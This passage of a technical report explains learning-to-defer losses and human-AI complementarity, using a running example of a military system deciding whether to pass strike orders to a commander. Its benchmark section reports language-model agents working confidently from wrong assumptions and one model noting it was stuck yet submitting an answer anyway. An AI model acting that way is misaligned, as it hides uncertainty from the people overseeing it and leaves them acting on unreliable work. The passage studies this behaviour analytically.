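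The deferral decision may still be correct, since it depends only on which share is largest, but the fault matters when someone uses the number itself. Rounding it down to 1 does not fix this, because the system would then treat an ordinary commander as infallible on a large part of its orders, and a cost calculation using this figure would assume a miss rate of zero.

Verma and Nalisnick fixed the fault by replacing the single set of shares with separate yes-or-no questions: whether the answer is "lawful", whether it is "unlawful", and whether the person will be right. Each option has a score, g. The loss for its question is log(1 + e^(−g)) when the correct reply is yes and log(1 + e^g) when it is no, and the total loss is the sum over the questions. The estimated chance that the person is right is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the score for "defer". A score of 1.5 gives 82 per cent, and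 no score can give more than 100 per cent.

This one-versus-all loss is also consistent. In the test with the simulated expert, its predicted chance differed from the actual frequency by an average of 3.01 percentage points, compared with 7.58 for the softmax version after rounding down. The one-versus-all loss also gave much better estimates of a simulated expert's errors in diagnosing skin lesions.

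One-versus-all methods have two drawbacks. The probabilities of the different answers no longer have to add up to 1, so only the probability of the most likely answer is usable. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that these methods may do worse when data are scarce or one class is much rarer than another, as would be the case with unlawful orders.

### When the model cannot represent every policy

The consistency guarantee assumes a model that can learn anything, which no real model can. A simple model can't do well on every case, so it should sacrifice accuracy on the cases that the person will handle. Mozannar and Sontag's loss discourages this. When the person is right about a case, a model that gives the true answer and "defer" a share of 0.5 each has a loss of 1.39. If it instead gives 0.99 to "defer" and 0.01 to the true answer, the loss rises to 4.62. Training therefore keeps improving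 the model's answers on cases that it should leave to the person.

Mozannar and Sontag encountered this in a test much like the example of rules A and B. The data came from two groups, the person was as good as possible on one of them, and the machine could draw only a single straight boundary. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average over 200 trials, but only after they changed the loss to ignore the true answer whenever the person was right. Without that change, or with only part of it, joint training did no better than separate training. The change also removes the guarantee of consistency.

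Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that solves the problem more cleanly:

−2 log (p + s), if the person was right;

−2 log p, if the person was wrong.

When the person is right, the loss depends only on the sum of the two shares, so the model can leave the case to the person without penalty. They proved that if some classifier and deferral policy of the chosen type make no errors together, minimising this loss finds such a pair, a property called realizable consistency. Neither Mozannar and Sontag's loss nor the one-versus-all loss has this property.

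Unfortunately, the new loss can have several low points, and training may settle in one that is not the lowest. Mozannar and colleagues also proved that no loss can avoid such difficulties completely. They considered a classifier and a deferral policy that each divide cases with a single straight boundary. Without deferral, a computer can quickly find a perfect boundary if one exists. With deferral, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find even a pair that does slightly better than tossing a coin, even when a perfect pair exists. (The proof assumes that two classes of problems, NP and RP, are different, as most computer scientists believe.)

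The case of a reviewer who calls every order lawful shows why. The pair then answers "unlawful" only if the system keeps the order and its classifier calls it unlawful. Finding the right pair therefore means finding two boundaries that together separate the unlawful orders from the rest, which earlier research had shown to be hard. The result concerns the worst possible data, so it does not rule out success on typical data.

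Mozannar and colleagues give an exact algorithm for moderately sized problems. It assigns each training case a yes-or-no variable for whether the system defers it and another for whether the classifier gets it wrong. A commercial solver searches for the classification and deferral boundaries that minimise the combined errors of the person and the classifier. On 1,000 artificial cases where the best possible error rate was about 7.5 per cent, the exact algorithm had an error rate of 11.2 per cent, compared with 17.8 per cent for the new loss and 21.4 per cent for the best earlier method. There are likely to be few confirmed unlawful orders to train on, so a small model fitted exactly may work better for them than a large network.

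Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that the new loss is also consistent in the original sense, which was an open question in 2023. They also placed it in a larger family of losses that replace −log t with other decreasing functions. One member, which uses 1 − t, keeps both guarantees when the penalty for deferring varies from case to case. It still counts all of the machine's errors equally, so the guarantees do not cover the barracks system, where carrying out an unlawful order is worse than refusing a lawful one.

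### What a better loss is worth

Mozannar and colleagues compared the methods on a range of datasets. The table gives joint accuracy in per cent for some of them. "Confidence only" is a version of Chow's rule.

| Data | Person | Confidence only | Separate models | Mozannar and Sontag's loss | One-versus-all | 2023 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | Simulated | 74.7 | 62.1 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
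| Small photographs | Real | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| Hate speech | Real | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| Very blurred or noisy images | Real | 75.6 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Reoffending by defendants | Real | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| Cloudy areas on chest X-rays | Real | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.3 |

The simulated person knew five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed at the rest, and in that test joint training beat separate models by 17 percentage points. With real people, the methods were usually within two points of each other. Chow's rule did best on four of the nine tests with real people, including the noisy images in the table. Real annotators don't have such sharply divided strengths, and they often struggle with the same images as the machine, so there is less to gain from modelling the annotators.

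Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommend trying the separate models first. Later losses haven't changed the results much. On three of the same datasets, the best of the 2024 losses from Mao, Mohri and Zhong was about half a percentage point more accurate than Mozannar and Sontag's, which is roughly how much results varied between runs.

The amount of data makes a larger difference. Mozannar and Sontag trained systems to work with the same kind of simulated expert, who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. With only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.12 per cent and separate models 62.33 per cent. With the full training set, the advantage was about one percentage point, averaged over experts who knew different numbers of classes. Mozannar and Sontag attribute much of the gain on small datasets to training one network instead of two.

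None of these losses controls who suffers from the remaining errors. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the separate-models method combined the classifier and the expert, the gap rose to 0.449.

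### When the reviewer's answers are scarce

A reviewer's answers may be missing for most cases. In another test by Mozannar and Sontag, only about 5,000 photographs had human answers, while 50,000 others had just the true label. They used the smaller set to train a model that predicted whether a person would be wrong, filled in the missing answers with its predictions, and trained the deferral system on both sets. Joint accuracy was 96.3 per cent, compared with 95.1 per cent for separate models and about 95.2 per cent for the simulated annotator alone. The method is limited by what the smaller set contains. If the commander never judged an order based on a stale database entry, the filled-in answers would not be useful for such orders.

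Estimating a miss rate takes especially many records, because only unlawful orders provide evidence about it. Suppose a commander has judged 50 orders like the barracks order, of which 10 were unlawful, and missed 2 of those 10. The estimated miss rate is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. The barracks system should defer if the rate is below 46 per cent and refuse if it is above, so these records are not enough to decide between the two. With 4 misses out of 20 unlawful orders, the interval is about 6 to 44 per cent, which is just narrow enough to support deferring.

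A designer who can collect only a few more answers from a reviewer should therefore choose which cases to ask about, a technique called active learning. The most useful cases are those where another answer could change the decision, such as a type of order for which the reviewer's estimated miss rate is close to the 46 per cent threshold. Another answer adds little if the estimate is already well established at 5 or 90 per cent. The designer should still pick some cases at random, since a reviewer may have a weakness that nobody thought to test.

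### Several reviewers, and new ones

The barracks system can defer to a commander or to a legal adviser, so it needs a "defer" option for each. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) developed loss functions for deferring to several experts, with either single-stage or two-stage training. In single-stage training, the classifier and the deferral policy are trained together. Two-stage training starts with a finished classifier, treats it as one of the experts, and trains the system only to choose among them. An army that buys a finished model from a contractor would probably have to use two-stage training.

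With three or more experts, however, the two-stage guarantees assume that at most one of them is right about any given case. That assumption fits poorly when the experts are a machine, a commander and a lawyer, who will all be right about most orders. The guarantees don't need it when there are only the machine and one reviewer.

In tests with simulated experts who each knew some of the classes, the new losses were slightly more accurate than older ones, by less than a percentage point in most comparisons, but the share of cases deferred could differ far more. On photographs of house numbers, the single-stage system was right 96.1 per cent of the time and handled 27 per cent of the cases itself. Two older systems were almost as accurate but deferred less: one was right 95.9 per cent of the time and handled 65 per cent of the cases, and the other was right 95.8 per cent of the time and handled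 79 per cent. Choosing a training method for a tiny gain in accuracy could therefore double or triple the number of orders sent to a commander, unless the designer adds a penalty for each deferral.

Commanders also change posts, and a system trained on one commander's errors may be wrong about the next. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) addresses this by grouping annotators who make similar mistakes, such as calling horses deer and trucks cars, and training a separate model for each group. A new person labels a small set of cases with known answers, and the system assigns that person to the group whose mistakes are most like theirs.

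In L2CU, the person answers every case and the model combines that answer with its own, so the method never defers. A deferral policy could still use the sorting step, with a new commander judging a set of old orders before taking over. But the method assumes that a person's mistakes depend only on the true answer. It would therefore give a commander the same miss rate for every unlawful order, while the barracks system most needs to learn how that rate differs between a target taken from this morning's images and one taken from a two-year-old database entry.

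Other researchers have developed deferral methods that adapt to new people, and Pitawela and colleagues describe two of them. L2D-Pop learns how to adjust its policy from a small sample of a new expert's decisions, but it needs every expert in the training data to have labelled every case. Expert-agnostic deferral (EA-L2D) can start without training data from the particular expert because it uses a Bayesian model, which starts from an assumption about how experts usually behave and corrects it as evidence arrives. For a commander who has judged only a handful of known cases, the estimate would still depend mostly on that assumption.

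### Do language-model agents know when to ask?

The systems described so far sort cases into a fixed set of answers. A military system built on a language model would probably work as an agent, taking many steps and deciding at each one whether to continue or ask someone. Its developers may not train it with a deferral loss, in which case whether it asks at the right time depends on what it learned in general training.

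Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 300 programming and database tasks. They took tasks that leading models could usually solve and hid or garbled three to five essential pieces of information in each. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick a stop had to be. The agent had a tool for asking questions of a simulated human, played by a language model. The simulated human supplied the missing information if a question addressed one of the gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

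An agent could not pass a task without filling every gap. To stop agents from succeeding by asking about everything, the researchers also scored the questions with Ask-F1. This is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of gaps that the agent asked about) and precision (the share of questions that addressed a gap), so it is low if either one is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 per cent, a precision of 8 per cent and an Ask-F1 of 14.5 per cent.

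Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information. When they had to ask for it, the best solved just under 40 per cent and the worst about 5 per cent. On the programming tasks, the best solved only about one in ten, and no model asked about more than half of the gaps in those tasks.

The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found many of the gaps in the database tasks, but asked broad or badly aimed questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at asking on database tasks, but in 45 per cent of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A barracks system that failed this way would record a doubt about the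 children in the yard and then assign the strike.

Most of the gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. When the researchers took away Claude's tools for exploring the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Similarly, nothing in the barracks order itself is suspicious. The conflict appears only when the system compares the database entry with the images, so a check of the order's text before work begins would miss it.

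Models can be trained to ask for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with a reward of 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap in the information, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a bonus for the share of gaps found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing missing information.

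However, the simulated human in HiL-Bench always answers correctly. An agent trained on this reward learns to recognise what it doesn't know, but never has a reason to doubt the reply. A commander who relied on the same stale database entry would give the agent a confident but wrong answer about the barracks, and its training would not have prepared it for that.

Newer models can at least take account of who is better placed to act. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent and a person shared a maze. Each controlled one figure, and either figure could reach the target. Each turn, the agent chose whether to move its own figure or give the move to the person. Three of the four models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, could reliably solve such mazes alone. These three gave the person the first move in 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of games when the person's route was shorter,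 and almost never when it wasn't. The fourth, Command R, solved only 22 per cent of mazes alone and involved the person about equally often regardless of who was closer.

The study was small, and four of its authors played the human role. Its agents could also work out the person's advantage by counting squares on a map. A strike order doesn't include the commander's miss rate on old targets, so an agent would still have to learn it from records of the commander's past judgements.

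## The conditions under which a team can beat both its members

Deferring an order to a human reviewer changes the result only when the reviewer and the machine would answer differently, so a deferral policy can gain nothing even when it uses the reviewer's exact error rates. If both would call an order to strike a barracks lawful, accuracy is the same whichever one decides. The team's gain therefore comes from the cases where they disagree, and the number of those cases limits how large it can be.

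### An accounting identity for deferral

Joint accuracy has two parts: the share of cases that the machine keeps and gets right, and the share that it defers and the reviewer gets right. The machine's own accuracy is the share it keeps and gets right, plus the share it defers but would have got right. Subtracting the machine's accuracy from joint accuracy removes all the kept cases, along with the deferred cases that both would get right. This leaves

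gain over the machine = share deferred where only the reviewer is right − share deferred where only the machine is right.

The same subtraction for the reviewer removes the deferred cases instead:

gain over the reviewer = share kept where only the machine is right − share kept where only the reviewer is right.

Each share is a fraction of all cases. The team shows complementarity if both gains are positive. The identity holds for any deferral policy, but it assumes that reviewers judge deferred cases as they would if they decided every case alone.

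In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rated examples for factual accuracy, and people took over the 280 on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI would have been right on 60.5 per cent of these, while the people's majority vote was right on 71.3 per cent, a net gain of about 30 correct answers. This raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, even though people were less accurate than the AI overall.

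In the opening example, the machine got 85 of 100 orders right, the commander 88 and the pair 92. For the pair to beat the commander by four, the orders that only the machine gets right must outnumber those that only the commander gets right by four among the orders the machine keeps. If both got the same nine orders wrong, the pair could get at most 91 right.

A team can beat both members on accuracy and still have a higher total loss than one of them. Suppose deferral removes 8 of the machine's 9 false alarms but adds 3 misses to its 6. The pair gets 90 orders right, more than either member alone. But with the losses from the barracks example, the pair's total loss is 93 before counting the delay, and the machine's alone is 87.

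A team's lead over its human reviewer can also grow while the team gets worse. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives an example in which assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 while people's unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, so the lead grows from 10 points to 15. If the AI alone scores a steady 75, the team's lead over its better member stays at 10, because the AI has replaced the person as the better member.

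### Two judges who are each right 80 times

Two equally accurate judges can make a very good team or one that is no better than either alone, depending on how much their errors overlap. In the table below, a machine and a reviewer each get 80 of 100 orders right, and only this overlap changes. Error correlation measures it. The correlation is 1 if they err on exactly the same orders, 0 if one's errors don't help predict the other's, and negative if they err on the same orders less often than they would by chance.

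| Errors | Both right | Only machine right | Only reviewer right | Both wrong | Error correlation | Best possible joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −0.25 | 100 |
| Unrelated | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Often coincide | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0.5 | 88 |
| Always coincide | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 80 |

The last column assumes a perfect policy, which defers every order that only the reviewer gets right and none that only the machine gets right. Deferring half the orders at random gains nothing in any row. With unrelated errors, for example, it would gain about 8 orders that only the reviewer gets right and lose about 8 that only the machine gets right. In the same case, a policy that defers 12 of the 16 orders that only the reviewer gets right, and 3 of the 16 that only the machine gets right, reaches 89. A team therefore needs members who make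 different errors and a policy that identifies, better than chance, the orders that only the reviewer gets right.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 lay people and four AI models to tell real evidence photographs, such as pictures of damaged cars, from AI-generated ones. Errors overlapped less between people and models than among the models: the correlation in correctness was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models. All four models missed the same 38.8 per cent of the fakes, compared with the roughly 10 per cent expected if their errors had been unrelated. The models came from three companies, so buying a second system from another contractor may catch far fewer of the first system's errors than an independent second opinion would.

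People sometimes caught a fake by asking whether the scene made sense. One image showed burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, but one participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. A commander might similarly find it odd for a barracks to have a washing line full of child-sized clothes.

A large difference in accuracy makes useful deferral harder even when errors are unrelated. If the machine is right on 90 of 100 orders and the reviewer on 70, only the reviewer is right on 7 and only the machine on 27. The policy has to defer on the 7 without also deferring on many of the 27. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was about 20 points more accurate than people on average, and people also found many of the examples it got wrong hard. Combining the two raised accuracy by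 0.1 to 0.4 points, to 69.3 per cent at best.

A team's performance also depends on how its members' errors are correlated. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a procedure in which a person and a machine judge a case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. In its simulations, the procedure compared best with a majority vote of people when people's errors were closely correlated with each other but not with the machine's. When people's errors matched the machine's but not each other's, it never beat both the majority vote and the machine. If a commander, a legal adviser and the machine all use the same target database, they are closer to this unfavourable case because the people's errors would resemble the machine's, although they would also resemble each other's.

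### When people see both answers

In most studies of human-AI teams, a person answers, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision, without any deferral. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses this arrangement by recording whether the person's initial answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are each right. The eight possible combinations are called reliance patterns.

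Two conditions on these patterns determine whether the team is better than both its members:

- human correction: when the final answer follows the person against the AI, it is right more often than wrong;
- algorithmic correction: when the final answer follows the AI against the person, it is right more often than wrong.

Campagner and colleagues proved that these conditions are together necessary and sufficient for complementarity if the team never overrules an answer that the person and the AI agree on. If the AI is more accurate than the person, it is enough to check human correction, because algorithmic correction then follows. The reverse is true if the person is more accurate.

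Campagner and colleagues studied people who combine judgements and treated deferral as a different problem, but their theorem also applies to deferral when the decision is yes-or-no. A deferral system always uses one member's answer, so it can't overrule an answer both would give. Human correction then means that the gain over the machine in the accounting identity is positive, and algorithmic correction means that the gain over the reviewer is positive.

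Deferral is harder in one respect than choosing between two known answers, because a deferral policy has to choose before the reviewer has answered and can't yet know where the reviewer and the machine disagree. It will inevitably send some orders on which they agree, which takes up the reviewer's time without affecting accuracy.

Campagner and colleagues tested the conditions on seven medical datasets. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The table's two right-hand columns show the number of final decisions in cases where the clinician and the AI had disagreed.

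| Study | Clinician alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Team (%) | Clinician kept own answer: right / wrong | Clinician switched to AI's answer: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
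| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

Of the seven studies, only the last three showed complementarity. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, so switching to the AI's answer helped more often than it hurt. The four that did not show complementarity all lacked human correction.

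The knee MRI and colorectal studies differed in how often clinicians were right to keep their own answer against the AI. Radiologists reading knee scans did so 440 times and were wrong in more than half of those cases, and their team did worse than the AI alone. Endoscopists in the colorectal study did so 1,205 times and were right in nearly four-fifths of those cases, and their team did better than either the endoscopists or the AI alone.

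The radiologists in the MRI study had a better opportunity to benefit from working with an AI than the participants in the colorectal study. The radiologists' initial answers and the AI's were both wrong in only 83 of 1,548 cases, so perfect choices between them would have given an accuracy of 95 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in the colorectal study. The error correlation calculated from the counts was only 0.04 in the MRI study, compared with 0.36 in the colorectal study. The MRI study used a simulated AI, which may be why its errors were so unrelated to the radiologists'. A team gains little from having members who make different errors if it can't tell whose answer is wrong.

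The clinicians also sometimes overruled an answer they had shared with the AI, which the first theorem rules out. In the X-ray study, they abandoned 16 shared answers that were right and 10 that were wrong. Campagner and colleagues therefore give a more general condition, in which the net gain from each kind of correction must exceed the net damage from overruling agreement. On the X-rays, the clinicians' own corrections gained a net 36 answers and the AI's gained a net 33, while overruling agreement lost a net 6. In the colorectal study, overruling agreement helped. It spoiled 173 shared right answers but fixed 245 shared errors, none of which a deferral policy could have fixed.

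### Is there a dominance trap?

Campagner and colleagues suggest that the four failures reflect a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The AI was the more accurate member in all four failures and the less accurate one in all three successes. If this explanation is right, we would expect clinicians to have given in to the AI more often in the failures than in the successes.

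Automation bias was often more common in the successful studies than in the four failures. In the failures, clinicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 9 to 15 per cent of the cases where this could have happened. In the successful studies, they did so in 10 per cent of such cases for X-rays, 22 per cent for ulcerative colitis and 36 per cent for colorectal lesions. Clinicians in the failures also generally kept their own answer more often when they disagreed with the AI, in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements compared with 47 to 73 per cent in the successes.

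Stubbornness explains the failures better. When the knee MRI radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent in the colorectal study. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, because a more accurate AI is right in most disagreements. A person who keeps their own answer in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will therefore fail the test of human correction.

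Seven datasets are too few to settle the question, especially as three came from a single project and most used a simulated AI. The clinicians also had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. A dominance trap might still appear where the AI answers first. But these data give reason to worry about reviewers who overrule a better machine. An army that urged its commanders to trust their own judgement would make this problem worse.

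### Why confidence is not enough

Confidence seems the obvious guide to who is right in a disagreement, but it can mislead even when both members are calibrated. Suppose a machine and a commander are each 80 per cent sure about some orders and 60 per cent sure about the others, with these results:

| Share of orders | Machine | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% sure, right | 80% sure, right |
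| 15% | 80% sure, wrong | 60% sure, right |
| 15% | 60% sure, right | 80% sure, wrong |
| 10% | 60% sure, wrong | 60% sure, wrong |

Suppose a machine and a commander judge the same 100 orders. Each is 80 per cent sure about 75 of them and gets 60 of those right, and is 60 per cent sure about the other 25 and gets 15 right. Both are therefore calibrated, and each is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the commander's 25 errors fall on the 25 orders about which the machine is less sure. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 70 per cent, the machine would keep the 75 orders about which it is more sure and defer the other 25 to the commander, who gets them all wrong. Joint accuracy would be 60 per cent, worse than either alone. If the machine instead deferred the 75 and kept the 25, joint accuracy would be 90 per cent. Nobody could tell which policy to use from separate records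 of the machine's and the commander's accuracy.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two or more members into a yes-or-no decision will, in some situation, be less accurate than the *worst* member, unless the rule in effect always follows the same member. This applies to averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following whoever is most confident.

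The theorem shows that such failures can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. Chow's rule did well in several of the tests with real people described earlier. But a designer who knows only that each member is calibrated has no guarantee against such failures. Peng and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply to learning to defer, because its training records show where each member does better.

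The one exception is complete certainty. A calibrated member who is completely certain is always right, so the team can safely follow that member. One member could therefore make every decision except those the other is certain are wrong. Being 95 per cent sure isn't enough, because a member may be wrong in most of the cases where it is 95 per cent sure and the other disagrees.

The photograph test comes close to this exception. None of the four models labelled a real photograph fake, so a person who accepted every "fake" label would have corrected some errors without adding any. But the test had only 200 real photographs, and a model that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of real photographs would still have about a 13 per cent chance of labelling all 200 correctly. Similarly, if a machine that checks for manifestly unlawful orders made no errors on a few hundred test orders, that would not prove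 that its certainty was justified.

### Fixed weights

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) sorts cases into kinds and assumes that, for each kind, the team's average error is a weighted average of the person's and the algorithm's. If the weights are the same for every kind, the team can't beat its better member, because its overall error is then a weighted average of the two members' overall errors, which is never below the smaller one. The team also can't beat its better member if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind.

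In one of their examples, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease in two equally common kinds of patient. The doctor's average error is 1.15 grades on one kind and 0.35 on the other, while the algorithm's is 0.2 and 0.8. Overall, the doctor's error is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5. Weighting the two equally for all patients gives an error of 0.625. Giving the doctor a weight of one quarter on the kind the algorithm grades better, and three quarters on the other, reduces the error to 0.45, which is lower than either achieves alone. But for the patients the doctor grades better, the average error rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46.

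A team can beat both its members even when they find the same cases hard. Donahue and colleagues changed the doctor's errors to 1.48 and 0.02 and the algorithm's to 0.53 and 0.47, so that both did worse on the same patients. With the same weights as before, the team's error was again 0.45. The *difference* between the members' errors must vary from one kind of case to another. For deferral, the weight on the reviewer is either 0 or 1, so Donahue and colleagues' general condition becomes the accounting identity that the machine's average error on the deferred cases must be higher than the reviewer's.

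The result on fixed weights depends on the assumption that the team's error lies between those of its members. The assumption holds for deferral, but it can fail when a team averages numerical estimates. If one member estimates that there are 20 civilians in a building, the other estimates 40, and there are actually 30, their average is exactly right.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied this kind of averaging when the person doesn't know how accurate the AI is. The person needs a way to use the AI's estimate that helps across a range of possible AI accuracies. If the AI's estimates are at least somewhat related to the truth, and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, a small adjustment towards the AI's new information is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, the adjustment is guaranteed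 to help only if the AI is informative enough and the person inaccurate enough to outweigh the overlap in their errors.

Real forecasts mostly did not meet this condition. GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with people's on a benchmark of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Byun and Wilder tried prompts that told the model to disagree or to look for what people had missed. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations. In that case, on the social science experiments, the combined estimate's squared error was about 6 per cent lower than that of the best estimate from the human forecasts alone. Newer models may make different errors, but higher accuracy alone would not make their errors differ from people's.

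### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who sees the machine's assessment can also misuse it by treating it as independent evidence when it isn't, an error called correlation neglect. Suppose a commander starts with even odds that soldiers are in a building, then reads an informant's report that should raise those odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The system also estimates 80 per cent, based entirely on the same report. A commander who counts this as a second source multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94 per cent sure without having learned anything new.

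Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this mistake outweighs the benefit of the AI's information. In their model, a person and an AI estimate a quantity from separate pieces of evidence, some of which both have. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, measures how much information each source provides. Let t₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, h that of the person's evidence and a that of the AI's, and let T be the sum of all three. The average squared error is then

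- 1 / (t₀ + h) for the person alone;
- 1 / (t₀ + a) for the AI alone;
- 1 / T + 2λa / T² for a person who sees the AI's estimate and neglects the overlap.

If t₀ and h are both 1 and the person already knows 60 per cent of the AI's evidence, the errors are as follows.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who sees the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 |
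| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 |

The weak AI makes the person perform slightly worse, because the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the new evidence. With the middle AI, the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. The strong AI still helps the person, but it does better alone than the team does.

If the overlap is below one-half, even a weak AI helps. Above one-half, the AI helps only if it reaches a minimum precision, which is 0.4 in this example. With these values of t₀ and h, an overlap above 75 per cent rules out complementarity, and the better member should decide alone.

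Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable AI will do better alone than with a person who neglects the overlap between its evidence and their own. This assumes that people never learn to correct for the overlap. In the model, someone who properly combined the AI's estimate with their own would never be worse off for seeing it. An interface that separated the AI's new evidence from what the person already had would also reduce the double counting.

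A deferral system can avoid double counting by sending the reviewer the order and its evidence without the machine's estimate. But the reviewer's evidence still overlaps with the machine's, so a commander who relies on the same stale database entry will correct few of the machine's mistakes.

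## What trials of human-AI teams have found

In experiments, teams of people and AI systems have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this by pooling 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

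The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as the share of images classified correctly or the error in a predicted house price. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between the team's average score and the better member's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average of 370 results was −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would put the team 2.3 points below its better member.

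The teams outperformed people alone by an average g of 0.64, or 6.4 points on the same test. That figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helps people are more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison between teams and their better member.

### Who was better alone

Results varied widely, and the strongest predictor was whether people or the AI did better alone. Teams beat both by an average g of 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

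Two of the experiments show the contrast well because one research group ran both with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |

In one trial, seeing an AI's answers helped people judge reviews, but they would have scored four points higher by copying those answers every time. In another, where people identified birds, an AI that was less accurate than the participants still raised their score by nine points.

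Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but arithmetic also explains part of the pattern, as it did in the medical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In the review task, the cases that only the AI got right outnumbered those that only the person got right by 18 in every 100, while in the bird task, the cases that only the person got right were more numerous by 8 in every 100.

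Teams did worse than the better of the human or AI alone when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and seemed to do better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Judging whether an order is lawful is a choice between fixed options, so it belongs with the tasks where teams did worse. Drafting the legal opinion on that order would be closer to a creative task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly change the team's performance.

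### Advice on every case is not deferral

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its answer first and a person then made the final decision. The average of −0.23 therefore doesn't measure how well deferral works, because a deferral policy leaves some cases to the machine alone. The average is more relevant to a barracks system that sends the commander every order along with the system's own assessment.

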